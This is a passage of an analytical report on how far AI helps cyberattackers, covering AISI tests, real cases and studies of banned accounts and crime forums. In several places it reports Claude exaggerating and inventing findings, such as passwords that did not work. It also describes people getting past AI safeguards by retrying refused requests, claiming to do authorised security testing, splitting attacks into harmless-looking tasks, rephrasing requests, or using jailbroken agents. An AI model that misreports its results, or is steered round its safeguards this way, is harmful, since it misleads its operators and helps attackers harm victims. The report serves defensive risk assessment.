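Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, offer a way around safeguards. AISI found that refusals barely hindered its tests of these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but retrying a few times usually worked. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, argues that smaller open models, especially when several work together, are already as good as the leading closed ones.

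AISI's measurements do not support the essay's claim for single models. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it tested, reached about step 11 of The Last Ones, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 in the NIST test. AISI did not test groups of models working together, so that part of the essay's argument remains open.

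If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model could match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Kimi K3's single success in ten suggests they can, at least partly.

### Defenders, detection and a way in

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was more demanding, but its protective software ran automatically, with no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

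The lack of a response makes the success rates hard to carry over to a real attack, because on these ranges a failed attempt costs only time and tokens. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts. If it can try five times unnoticed, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

If defenders notice the first failure and close the route, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Detection can also stop an attempt that would otherwise have worked. In a 32-step attack where each step has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who can stop it, about 19 per cent of attempts would finish undetected, even if the model made no technical mistakes.

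These percentages are invented, and a capable agent might learn to avoid detection. Irregular tests evasion, among other skills, in short, separate challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in that set at least once. But a model that can evade a defence when that is the task might not stay hidden through a long attack, where stealth is one of many concerns.

Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders would be much more complex and expensive. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders can use AI too, so a test of attack alone overstates how far AI shifts the balance toward attackers.

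Detection can also lead to arrest, and an operator who doesn't understand what the agent is doing may not know which actions leave evidence. Security knowledge could matter more for avoiding arrest than for completing the technical steps, but neither RAND nor AISI measured this. Their tests, like the experiments with people, also left out patience and the cost of replacing blocked infrastructure. The tests cost little to run, and a later section covers what that means for an attacker's budget.

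Zero Energy was also unlike most real companies. It was small and had no cloud services, real users, or old, neglected systems like those that build up in a large organisation. The lack of old systems and careless users probably made it harder to attack than a typical network, since both give attackers openings. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats progress at the AI frontier as changing the risk for all organisations. That seems reasonable for companies with weaker technical protection than Zero Energy, but the test provides less evidence about companies with a good security team on duty.

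The researchers also set the objective and connected the model to a network that contained the target. An outsider trying to steal model weights would have to find out where the company keeps them and then reach a system that connects to that location.

Zero Energy came closest to testing that last part, because its design required the models to break into outward-facing machines before they could reach the internal services. But Zorz reports that AISI had misconfigured the router, which let the models reach those services directly. Finding the mistake took skill, and real networks contain mistakes too. But the mistake also let the models skip the stage that would have shown whether they could get in from outside.

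## Case reports of attacks carried out with AI

Reports of real attacks cover some conditions that the experiments and agent tests left out, such as human defenders and the risk of prison. They come from security teams that found an attacker's files, from AI developers that can read what their users typed, and from prosecutors. None of them can show what the same attacker would have achieved without AI, so any estimate of the uplift is partly a judgement.

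### The firewall campaign of January and February 2026

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a low-resource attacker in unusual detail in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Its security team found a server where the attacker had left tools, attack plans and stolen data open to anyone. The files showed that the Russian-speaking attacker had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS believes the attacker was one person or a small group, probably after money, and knows of no link to a state.

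The attacker's software searched for administrators' login pages that firewall owners had left open to the internet, then tried common passwords. It got in where the password was weak or reused and there was no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. SL1's multifactor authentication, applied to every device, would have blocked these logins.

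The attacker compromised about 15 firewalls a day. The 600 firewalls belonged to fewer than 600 organisations because some victims had several. Each firewall stored passwords and a description of the network behind it, which the attacker used to get further inside. In several organisations the attacker took the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware attackers often do this first, because a victim without backups has more reason to pay. AWS does not report any ransom demands.

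The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. They used one to write software, plan attacks and help with everyday tasks, and a second when they got stuck inside a particular network. They once gave the second service a full map of a victim's systems, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the rest of them. The server also held many AI-written programs for scanning, sorting stolen files, extracting passwords and displaying results. AWS says that this much custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

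The software was not very good. Comments in the code repeated the names of functions, more work had gone into the formatting than the functions, and the main scanning tool broke under unusual conditions. But the software worked well enough on easy targets, and AWS concludes that the attacker's advantage came from efficiency and scale, not deeper technical skill. This complicates the idea that AI mainly raises skill, because in terms of RAND's table, AI replaced extra people at least as clearly as it supplied expertise.

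#### Failures against patched systems

According to the attacker's notes, attempts at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks repeatedly failed. Some targets had patched the known flaws, some had closed the network ports the attacks needed, and some ran operating system versions that the flaws did not affect. The attacker concluded that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected".

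Many of these failures are weak evidence of the attacker's skill, because a professional using the same known flaws would also fail against a patched system and would need a different route or a new flaw. What the attacker did next is better evidence. According to AWS, the AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan and could not adapt attack code or work out why it had failed.

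That weakness may have come as much from how the attacker used AI as from the models. The agents in RAND's retest adapted to results by themselves, so an equally skilled attacker who gave one the whole task might have got further. But the agent would still have needed a security flaw to exploit, and the best-protected victim may not have had one it could reach.

#### Moving on from hardened targets

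When the attacker met stronger defences, they usually moved on to an easier target. AWS takes this as a sign of limited skill, but a skilled criminal who wanted money and had thousands of other targets might do the same. We can't tell whether the attacker lacked patience or had no reason to use it, though they did keep the campaign going for more than five weeks.

Either way, the number of victims says little about the danger to any particular company. Assured (2026) reports that the attacker's logs covered over 2,500 potential targets in more than 100 countries. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of getting into each of 2,500 targets. The expected number of victims is:

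2,500 × 0.02 = 50

An attacker who wants one specific company's model weights still has only a 2 per cent chance of getting them, and less if that company is better protected than most. AI that makes it easier to try more targets raises the chance of breaching at least one of them without changing the chance of breaching a particular one. This is consistent with RAND's decision to place untargeted campaigns in OC1.

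#### Poor secrecy, and what the attacker could have done without AI

The attacker stored plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on the same server as the tools. AWS could reconstruct the campaign largely because of this mistake. AI had written much of what was on the server, but using it had not prevented the mistake.

How much the attacker could have done without AI is less certain. AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium, based on the code, the notes and the failures, and believes that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. But criminals were scanning the internet for weak passwords long before language models, often with free tools, and this attacker used several such tools. Someone with low-to-medium skill could probably have broken into some of these firewalls without AI. AI's contribution is easier to see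 in the number of victims and in the work after breaking in, when the attacker had to make sense of many unfamiliar networks.

Assured also reports that the attacker built a program to pass information about victims' networks to models including DeepSeek and Claude, which returned step-by-step plans. Building it took either some programming ability or some skill at getting AI to write it. The attacker's plans referred to academic research on AI hacking agents. This amateur had put real effort into learning to use AI, and a less interested person might have gained less.

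### Extortion and ransomware with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes two criminal cases in which these kinds of help are easier to tell apart. In the first, one criminal used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

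Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped disguise malicious programs as ordinary software. It also helped choose what to steal and studied victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, though Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. One payment of $75,000 would be more than seven times RAND's budget for an OC2 operation, so a successful attacker might soon have more to spend.

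Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that Claude raised the operator's skill. The operator gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a false story about authorised security testing, which suggests that they already knew something about attacking networks. Claude also made tactical decisions itself, but Anthropic does not say which parts of the attack the operator could have carried out without it.

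The second case is more clearly about skill. A seller based in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. From at least January 2025, the seller advertised it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. The programs could also delete backup copies and avoid some security software. Anthropic believes that the seller could not have written the encryption or evasion features, or fixed problems with them, without Claude.

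The seller's other skills seem to have been adequate. The seller offered three products, made video demonstrations and used anonymous services to deal with customers. They did not need access to any victim's network, because buyers would have to get that themselves. Anthropic does not identify any buyers or victims, so we don't know how well the ransomware worked in practice.

Criminals could buy or rent ransomware before AI could write it, so an attacker with a few hundred dollars did not need to know how encryption works. The two cheaper packages, at $400 and $800, fit within RAND's $1,000 budget for an OC1 operation. AI let the person in this case start selling ransomware. It made attacks easier for buyers only if AI-written ransomware is cheaper or better than what they could already get, and Anthropic does not compare them.

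Anthropic infers the seller's lack of skill from their conversations with Claude. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because competent programmers also ask AI to do things they could do themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. The two might look alike in how much code Claude wrote for them. They differ in the sort of question they asked, and only Anthropic can examine the full conversations.

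### A man without programming experience

Before AI agents were common, Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, on 27 May 2024 for allegedly creating a computer virus with generative AI. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that he was unemployed and was believed to have used a home computer and a smartphone. La Nación (2024), citing the *Japan Times*, reports that he had no previous programming experience.

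Hayashi made the malware, which was designed to encrypt files and demand cryptocurrency, around the end of March 2023. Arab News reports that the AI tools were free, and that Hayashi told police he wanted "easy money" and thought he could do anything with AI. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he got around the chatbots' restrictions by repeatedly rephrasing his requests, and that he said the code had taken him less than six hours.

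In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court found him guilty of creating a computer virus and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) repeats a report that he had also used illegal source code. If so, the chatbots had to supply less skill, because adapting or combining existing malware is easier than writing it from scratch.

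Hayashi was convicted of making the virus, not of attacking anyone with it. To make money from it, he would also have had to get it onto a victim's computer, avoid security software, collect a payment and escape the police. In the terms used for the RAND trial, the chatbots' help looks like onboarding uplift, because it got a beginner through a step that would normally put beginners off. The case provides almost no evidence about whether he could have managed the remaining steps.

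### Insiders who asked AI for commands

Unlike Hayashi, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter had insider access. They worked for a company in Washington that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The company fired both men on 18 February 2025 after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal record.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes the next hour. The company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and his attempt to connect five minutes later failed. Muneeb was still connected, and at about 4:56 he locked other users out of a government agency's database and gave the command to delete it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. The Record reports that one agency lost a month of freedom-of-information requests.

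At 4:59, a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the logs of what he had done. At 5:44, he asked a similar question about another type of system. Prosecutors say the brothers turned to AI whenever they did not know the database commands they needed. However, the only questions quoted in the indictment are about clearing logs, and the first came after Muneeb had begun deleting databases.

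The uplift here was probably small. A search engine could likely have answered both questions, perhaps a little more slowly. The brothers already had a general understanding of computers and lacked only some specific commands. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes how both pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access protected and government computers and went to prison.

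Access made a much bigger difference. The brothers had worked for the same employer, had similar criminal records and were apparently together that afternoon, so Sohaib could presumably have used the same AI tool. Muneeb's working login let him delete 96 databases, while Sohaib could not connect. The comparison resembles the trial with employee logins suggested earlier, though it involves only two people and was not an experiment.

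The brothers were caught despite using AI. They also wiped their work laptops, but investigators recovered the times they ran the commands and the wording of the questions they asked the AI, and both became evidence. The US Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* announced the arrests in December 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, and a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy and password trafficking, among other charges, that May.

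For an AI company, the more worrying insider would be a current employee who has time to plan and can reach model weights but does not know how to copy them unnoticed. AI could supply some of the expertise that RAND's OC3 insiders lack, without the insider recruiting an accomplice. In the Akhter case, insiders looked for this kind of help, but only for simple tasks and after they had lost their jobs.

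### A state-backed group that used AI to save labour

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by an attacker with far more resources. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of these organisations.

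The group built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. The group's operators claimed to work for genuine security firms, and each task looked harmless by itself. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as breaking in or taking data.

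Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If human labour were the only limit, and Claude's work were as good as a person's, the same staff could do between five and ten times as much:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5
1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

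The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which took time and some expertise, and a novice might have wasted days on a false result.

The report contains no evidence that the group needed AI to understand hacking. It was already well resourced and professionally organised, and after the first stage it apparently passed its access to other teams, which could stay in a victim's network and use the intelligence. The firewall attacker had nobody to take over a difficult target, and may have had no use for such a target.

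Claude may have supplied some skill too, since it found weaknesses and wrote attack code. But Anthropic can see only what the group did with Claude, so it can't tell whether the group's specialists could have done the same work. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, and its custom software served mainly to connect them to Claude. Anthropic took this as a warning that less experienced and less well-funded groups could copy the method.

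### Less skilled attackers with agents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted a similar way of working. The attackers included a state espionage operator, financially motivated criminals working separately, and a lone political activist who used stolen keys to paid AI services. Each attacked several victims in campaigns that Anthropic believes would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

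One case suggests that the maximum skill attackers could reach with AI had risen since the firewall campaign. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation, partly run by Chinese undergraduates, that had Claude searching for software flaws around the clock. In one month it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which RAND associates with the top of its scale. Some may not be real zero-days, since a model can report flaws that turn out to be useless. The undergraduates may also be highly skilled, even though they don't work for a government.

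News reports also describe operators who seem closer to novices. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies while AI agents did nearly all the technical work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a hacker using autonomous agents allegedly broke into more than 100 companies' websites at an estimated cost of about $5,000. That total is within RAND's budget for OC2 and works out to less than $50 a website.

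The third report, *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026), relays findings from the security company SOCRadar about a French speaker who attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days. The attacker typed 1,801 instructions in ordinary, misspelled French, and the agent wrote the programs that scanned the targets, attacked them and removed data. AI took over more of the technical work here than in the firewall campaign, where the attacker still had to deal with failed steps.

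These operators had many victims or targets and low costs, as one would expect from the agent tests. None of the three reports describes a long attack on one well-defended organisation. The reports also probably understate how much newer models could help such operators. In its September report, Anthropic found no attacks that used its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, and it attributes this partly to those models' safeguards.

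### How cases come to light

Nearly all the low-skill cases involve poor secrecy. The firewall attacker and the French speaker left their files on open servers, and Fadilpašić reports that the beginner who breached 14 companies also left gaping holes in their own security. AI may give novices technical skill without the ability to stay hidden, but these cases are weak evidence for that, because investigators found some of them through those mistakes.

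A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all AI-assisted attackers are careless and half are careful, and that investigators find 40 per cent of the careless ones and 5 per cent of the careful ones. The share of known attackers who are careless would be:

(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

Nearly nine in ten known cases would involve a careless attacker, even though only half of the attackers were careless. The percentages are invented, but any large difference in detection rates would skew the known cases in a similar way. A novice whose AI gave good advice about secrecy might never appear in a report, or might appear as an unidentified attacker of unknown skill.

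AI can help with some kinds of concealment. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and automatically rebuilt any malware that had been caught. But that operator knew what to ask for, and hiding malware from security software is a different problem from keeping one's own server private.

Failed attacks are also missing from the record. Someone who asks an agent to rob a bank and fails is unlikely to make the news, so we can't estimate from these cases how often novices succeed. Victims have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins, and companies choose which investigations to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Its separate study of 832 banned accounts covers a broader group.

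The publishers also have commercial interests, some of which conflict. AWS recommends its own security products at the end of its report. Reporting attacks carried out with Claude gives Anthropic a reputation for openness and shows that the model is capable, but it could also lead to regulation or lose the company customers. The basic facts of the cases are probably reliable. Claims about what an attacker could not have done without AI deserve more caution, because outsiders can rarely check them.

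Different investigators also see different attributes. An AI developer can read an attacker's requests but usually can't see their savings, their accomplices or the tools they use elsewhere. AWS had the attacker's files but no confirmed identity. Police and courts can establish someone's job, criminal record and access, but they prosecute few such cases and may take years. The reports therefore cover skill in much more detail than money or patience, and an attribute that a report leaves out may still have changed.

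The table covers the six main cases. "Changed" means the source describes AI improving that attribute or doing work that would normally require it. People and working time share a row because the sources rarely separate them.

| Attribute | Firewall attacker | Extortion operator | Ransomware seller | Hayashi | Akhter brothers | State-backed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Changed for routine steps; unchanged for adapting to failure | Changed, but starting skill unclear | Changed: AI wrote malware the seller apparently could not | Changed, with help from existing malicious code | Changed slightly: commands they did not know | Not stated; already professional |
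| People and working time | Changed: tools that would suggest a whole team | Changed: one operator had the impact of a team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Changed: AI did 80–90% of tactical work |
| Money | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unchanged: unemployed, used free tools | Not stated | Unchanged: already well resourced |
| Infrastructure | Changed in part: AI wrote software for the attacker's servers | Not stated | Changed in part: AI helped build control software for buyers | Unchanged: home computer and smartphone | Unchanged: employer's systems | Changed in part: AI worked within the group's own system |
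| Access | Changed in part: AI helped the search for weak logins | Changed in part: AI looked for ways in | Not stated; left to buyers | Not stated | Unchanged: one login still worked | Changed in part: AI broke into a handful of targets |
| Patience | Unchanged: moved on from hardened targets | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unchanged: other teams continued the work |
| Legal reach | Not stated; no known state backing | Not stated | Not stated | Unchanged: convicted | Unchanged: one pleaded guilty, one convicted at trial | Unchanged: state sponsor |

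## Observation of large numbers of attackers

Case reports can't show what a typical attacker gains from AI, a question better suited to larger samples. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied nearly 98,000 discussion threads from underground cybercrime forums. The two studies reached almost opposite conclusions about low-skilled attackers. Then, in autumn 2026, government agencies began reporting a wave of AI-assisted attacks. The main British account is the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026).

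| | Banned Claude accounts | Forum threads | Government incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 832 accounts | 97,895 threads, with 3,203 coded by hand | No published count |
| Dates | March 2025 to March 2026 | November 2022 to 10 December 2025 | Mainly August to early December 2026 |
| What the observers saw | Attackers' use of Claude | What forum members wrote to each other | Signs of attacks on victims' systems |
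| What they mostly missed | Other AI models, undetected accounts, results of attacks | Private groups, people who don't post, results of attacks | Attackers' identity and skill, attacks nobody noticed |

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts for similar activity that year, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify. They matched what each user did with Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 methods.

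Most users wanted help with preparation. About 67 per cent used Claude to develop malware, and 65 per cent used it to disguise files or data. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

More than 6.5 per cent of these attackers may have moved through a network, because they could have done so with ordinary tools or another company's model. The attacker in the Amazon firewall case, for example, used two AI services. The low figure is still evidence of what Claude contributed. Although 80 per cent of the accounts used Claude Code, most attackers seem to have used it to write code rather than to carry out attacks.

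### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100. It has three components: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Classical formulas multiply their components, but this score adds them:

Classical risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Anthropic's score = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

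Multiplying the components makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because a single zero makes the product zero, just as an attack fails when it lacks something essential. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserved attention, and a zero can mislead there. Someone might use Claude to write working malware and have no known victims yet. Their multiplied score would be zero because there was no impact, even though Anthropic would want to catch them before the malware did any damage.

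The other example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. The user has no harmful intent, so the multiplied score would again be zero. But the incident would show that the model can give a beginner something dangerous, and Anthropic may need to add a safeguard.

Adding the components can also change which of two accounts ranks higher. Suppose each component has a maximum of 10. One account scores 9, 8 and 1, with the 1 for impact, and another scores 5 on all three:

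9 × 8 × 1 = 72, and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125

9 + 8 + 1 = 18, and 5 + 5 + 5 = 15

The first account ranks higher only when the components are added. An attacker who has achieved almost nothing can therefore receive a fairly high score. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this 23-point rise, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points if the accounts were split evenly between the two periods.

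The typical account may not have changed much, though. When many scores lie close to a cut-off, a small increase in all of them can push many over it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points out of 100 would produce the whole change.

Guru and colleagues attribute the rise partly to attackers asking for more hands-on help. Searching for user accounts on a victim's network became 8.9 per cent more common and automated data theft 6.2 per cent more common, while developing tools became 12 per cent less common. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled users bring Claude into live operations. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

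Better models may also have raised the score, which includes the model's contribution. A more capable Claude could raise it even if the attackers and their requests stayed the same. That would count as uplift, but it wouldn't show whether the attackers broke into more organisations.

### The weak link between skill and risk

Skill is one of the things the score takes into account. To avoid comparing skill with itself, Guru and colleagues removed it and checked how well it predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that skill accounts for:

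0.28² ≈ 0.08

Differences in skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled, and that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

A weak correlation is what we would expect if AI made up for missing skill, but it could have other causes. An account is more likely to attract attention if its user is obviously skilled or asks for something very harmful, so unskilled users with harmless requests rarely end up in the sample. Leaving them out weakens the correlation. Mistakes in judging skill from someone's use of Claude would weaken it further. An unskilled user may also leave more of the work to the model, which could raise the part of the score that measures the model's contribution.

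The real relationship between an attacker's skill and the danger they pose is therefore probably stronger than 0.28. The study also can't show that the relationship has weakened, because there is no comparable figure from before AI.

The number of methods an attacker used was an equally poor guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group, scored 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its agents carried out many stages of an attack in sequence, with little human help. The median account used 16 methods, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a well-resourced, mature operation five years earlier. An analyst who still judges attackers by the variety of their methods could easily place an amateur in too high a tier.

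### What criminals told each other about AI

Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write a program from plain-language requests). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began after the start of November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

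The researchers chose three sets of threads to label by hand: 300 at random, another 300 spread across different topics, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as apparently about AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the flagged threads were irrelevant. The rest gave a misleading picture by themselves, because the model had flagged fewer than 3 per cent of all the threads. The other two samples showed that members more often discussed AI for purposes such as spam and low-level fraud. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

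The researchers found that low-skilled users gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. Many were excited about "dark AI" services such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without restrictions, but people who tried them often reported that the code didn't work without expert guidance. Users who could already program saved time on routine tasks, partly because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

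AI made more difference to schemes that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, people had to do a lot of editing and supervision.

#### Why more skill might not help

Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of technical skill rarely holds back this kind of crime. A beginner can download a script or rent an attack service without understanding how either works. The harder parts of the business include managing customers, avoiding detection and turning the proceeds into usable money. If they are right, AI that raises only skill leaves the main obstacles in place.

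That argument applies best to crimes that many people commit in much the same way. A script for a common scam is easy to find, but probably nobody sells one for stealing a particular company's model weights. Technical skill should matter more when attackers can buy or copy less of what they need.

Ready-made scripts also help to explain why novices seemed to gain more in experiments than on the forums. The uplift ratio, U, depends on what the person could have done without AI. Suppose a novice succeeds 5 per cent of the time unaided, 30 per cent with a script and 30 per cent with a chatbot. Then U is:

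30 ÷ 5 = 6, compared with no help

30 ÷ 30 = 1, compared with the script

Participants in an experiment probably have no ready-made script for their challenge, so the first comparison is closer to their situation, while forum members usually face the second.

#### Restrictions and missing evidence

The forum members also complained about restrictions. After late 2024, ways of getting around a mainstream chatbot's safeguards usually stopped working within a week. Some members switched to open models they could run themselves, but these were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards slowed novices down, though determined users could get past them.

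Part of their case is that they found very little evidence of forum members selling AI-based tools or writing guides to using AI. They would expect such tools or guides if AI gave criminals a real advantage, because forum members have sold or written them for earlier technologies. They also found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal operations.

This is a reasonable argument, since forum members can win status and customers by demonstrating a method that works. But a successful attacker may prefer to keep a good method private. Many criminals may also have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord, and the study doesn't cover invitation-only groups. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and limit their conclusion to the period before 2026. The message to industry in the University of Edinburgh's summary of the research, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*,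 is "don't panic yet".

### Why the two studies disagree

The forum study describes ordinary users and the Anthropic study describes people whose behaviour was serious enough to get them banned, so both can be accurate. Suppose 100,000 novices try to use AI for hacking and 0.5 per cent of them become capable of a serious attack. Someone reading their forum posts would find 199 disappointed people for every success, while an AI developer looking for dangerous accounts would mostly find the 500 who succeeded.

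For a company deciding how to protect itself, those 500 new attackers matter more than the average novice's experience. Neither study can estimate the number of new attackers, because neither has data on how many people tried to use AI for hacking.

The tools also differed, as forum members mostly discussed chatbots and coding assistants, whereas most of the banned accounts used Claude Code. RAND's two tests give some reason to think this matters, because agents solved all the challenges that most people with chatbots had failed. But Anthropic's data doesn't clearly support this explanation, because users who had only the chat interface scored about as high as those with Claude Code. Selection may be hiding a difference, since a chat user who got nothing useful would be less likely to end up in the sample.

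The different dates probably explain some of the disagreement. About three-quarters of the forum study's period came before Anthropic's first month of data. Anthropic found the higher scores in the six months from about September 2025, and the forum data covers only about the first three of those months. Threads from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about agents that became widely available later.

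The researchers also had different kinds of information. Forum posts contain people's opinions of their own progress, which may be wrong. Hughes and colleagues mention a study of software developers who expected AI to make them faster but took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks with it. A forum member might also dismiss a tool that was useful. Anthropic could see what people did with Claude but often not what happened afterwards, so it might give a high score to malware that never infected anyone.

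The two studies do agree that attackers rarely let AI run an attack. Few of the banned users had Claude move through a victim's network, and Hughes and colleagues saw very little use of agents.

### Attack frameworks in the autumn of 2026

That changed with the spread of attack frameworks, which connect an AI model to hacking tools and let it carry out the steps of an attack. Security professionals built them for authorised testing. One of them, ARTEX, came out as open-source software in July 2026, so anyone could download and modify it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News, notes that the FBI has traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August.

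On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists ARTEX and five other frameworks the agency named. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks were faster and more thorough, learned immediately from failed attempts, and cost little to run on many targets.

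*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the frameworks rapidly tested everything a target had connected to the internet, with results ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw.

#### How firm is the reported increase?

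Only three weeks earlier, the NCSC had been more cautious. In its annual review, published on 3 November, it reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

The two statements may be compatible, because the first was about whether exploitation was keeping pace with the number of newly discovered flaws, while the attacks reported later in the month used old, familiar weaknesses. Officials may also have written the annual review before many of the autumn's reports reached them.

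The NCSC gave no figures, so we can't tell how large the increase was. Some of it could be due to victims getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. If there were 1,000 attacks every month and the share that victims recognised as AI-assisted rose from 5 to 15 per cent, reports would triple even though the number of attacks stayed the same. Recognition probably improved after agencies began to publish the traces that ARTEX leaves.

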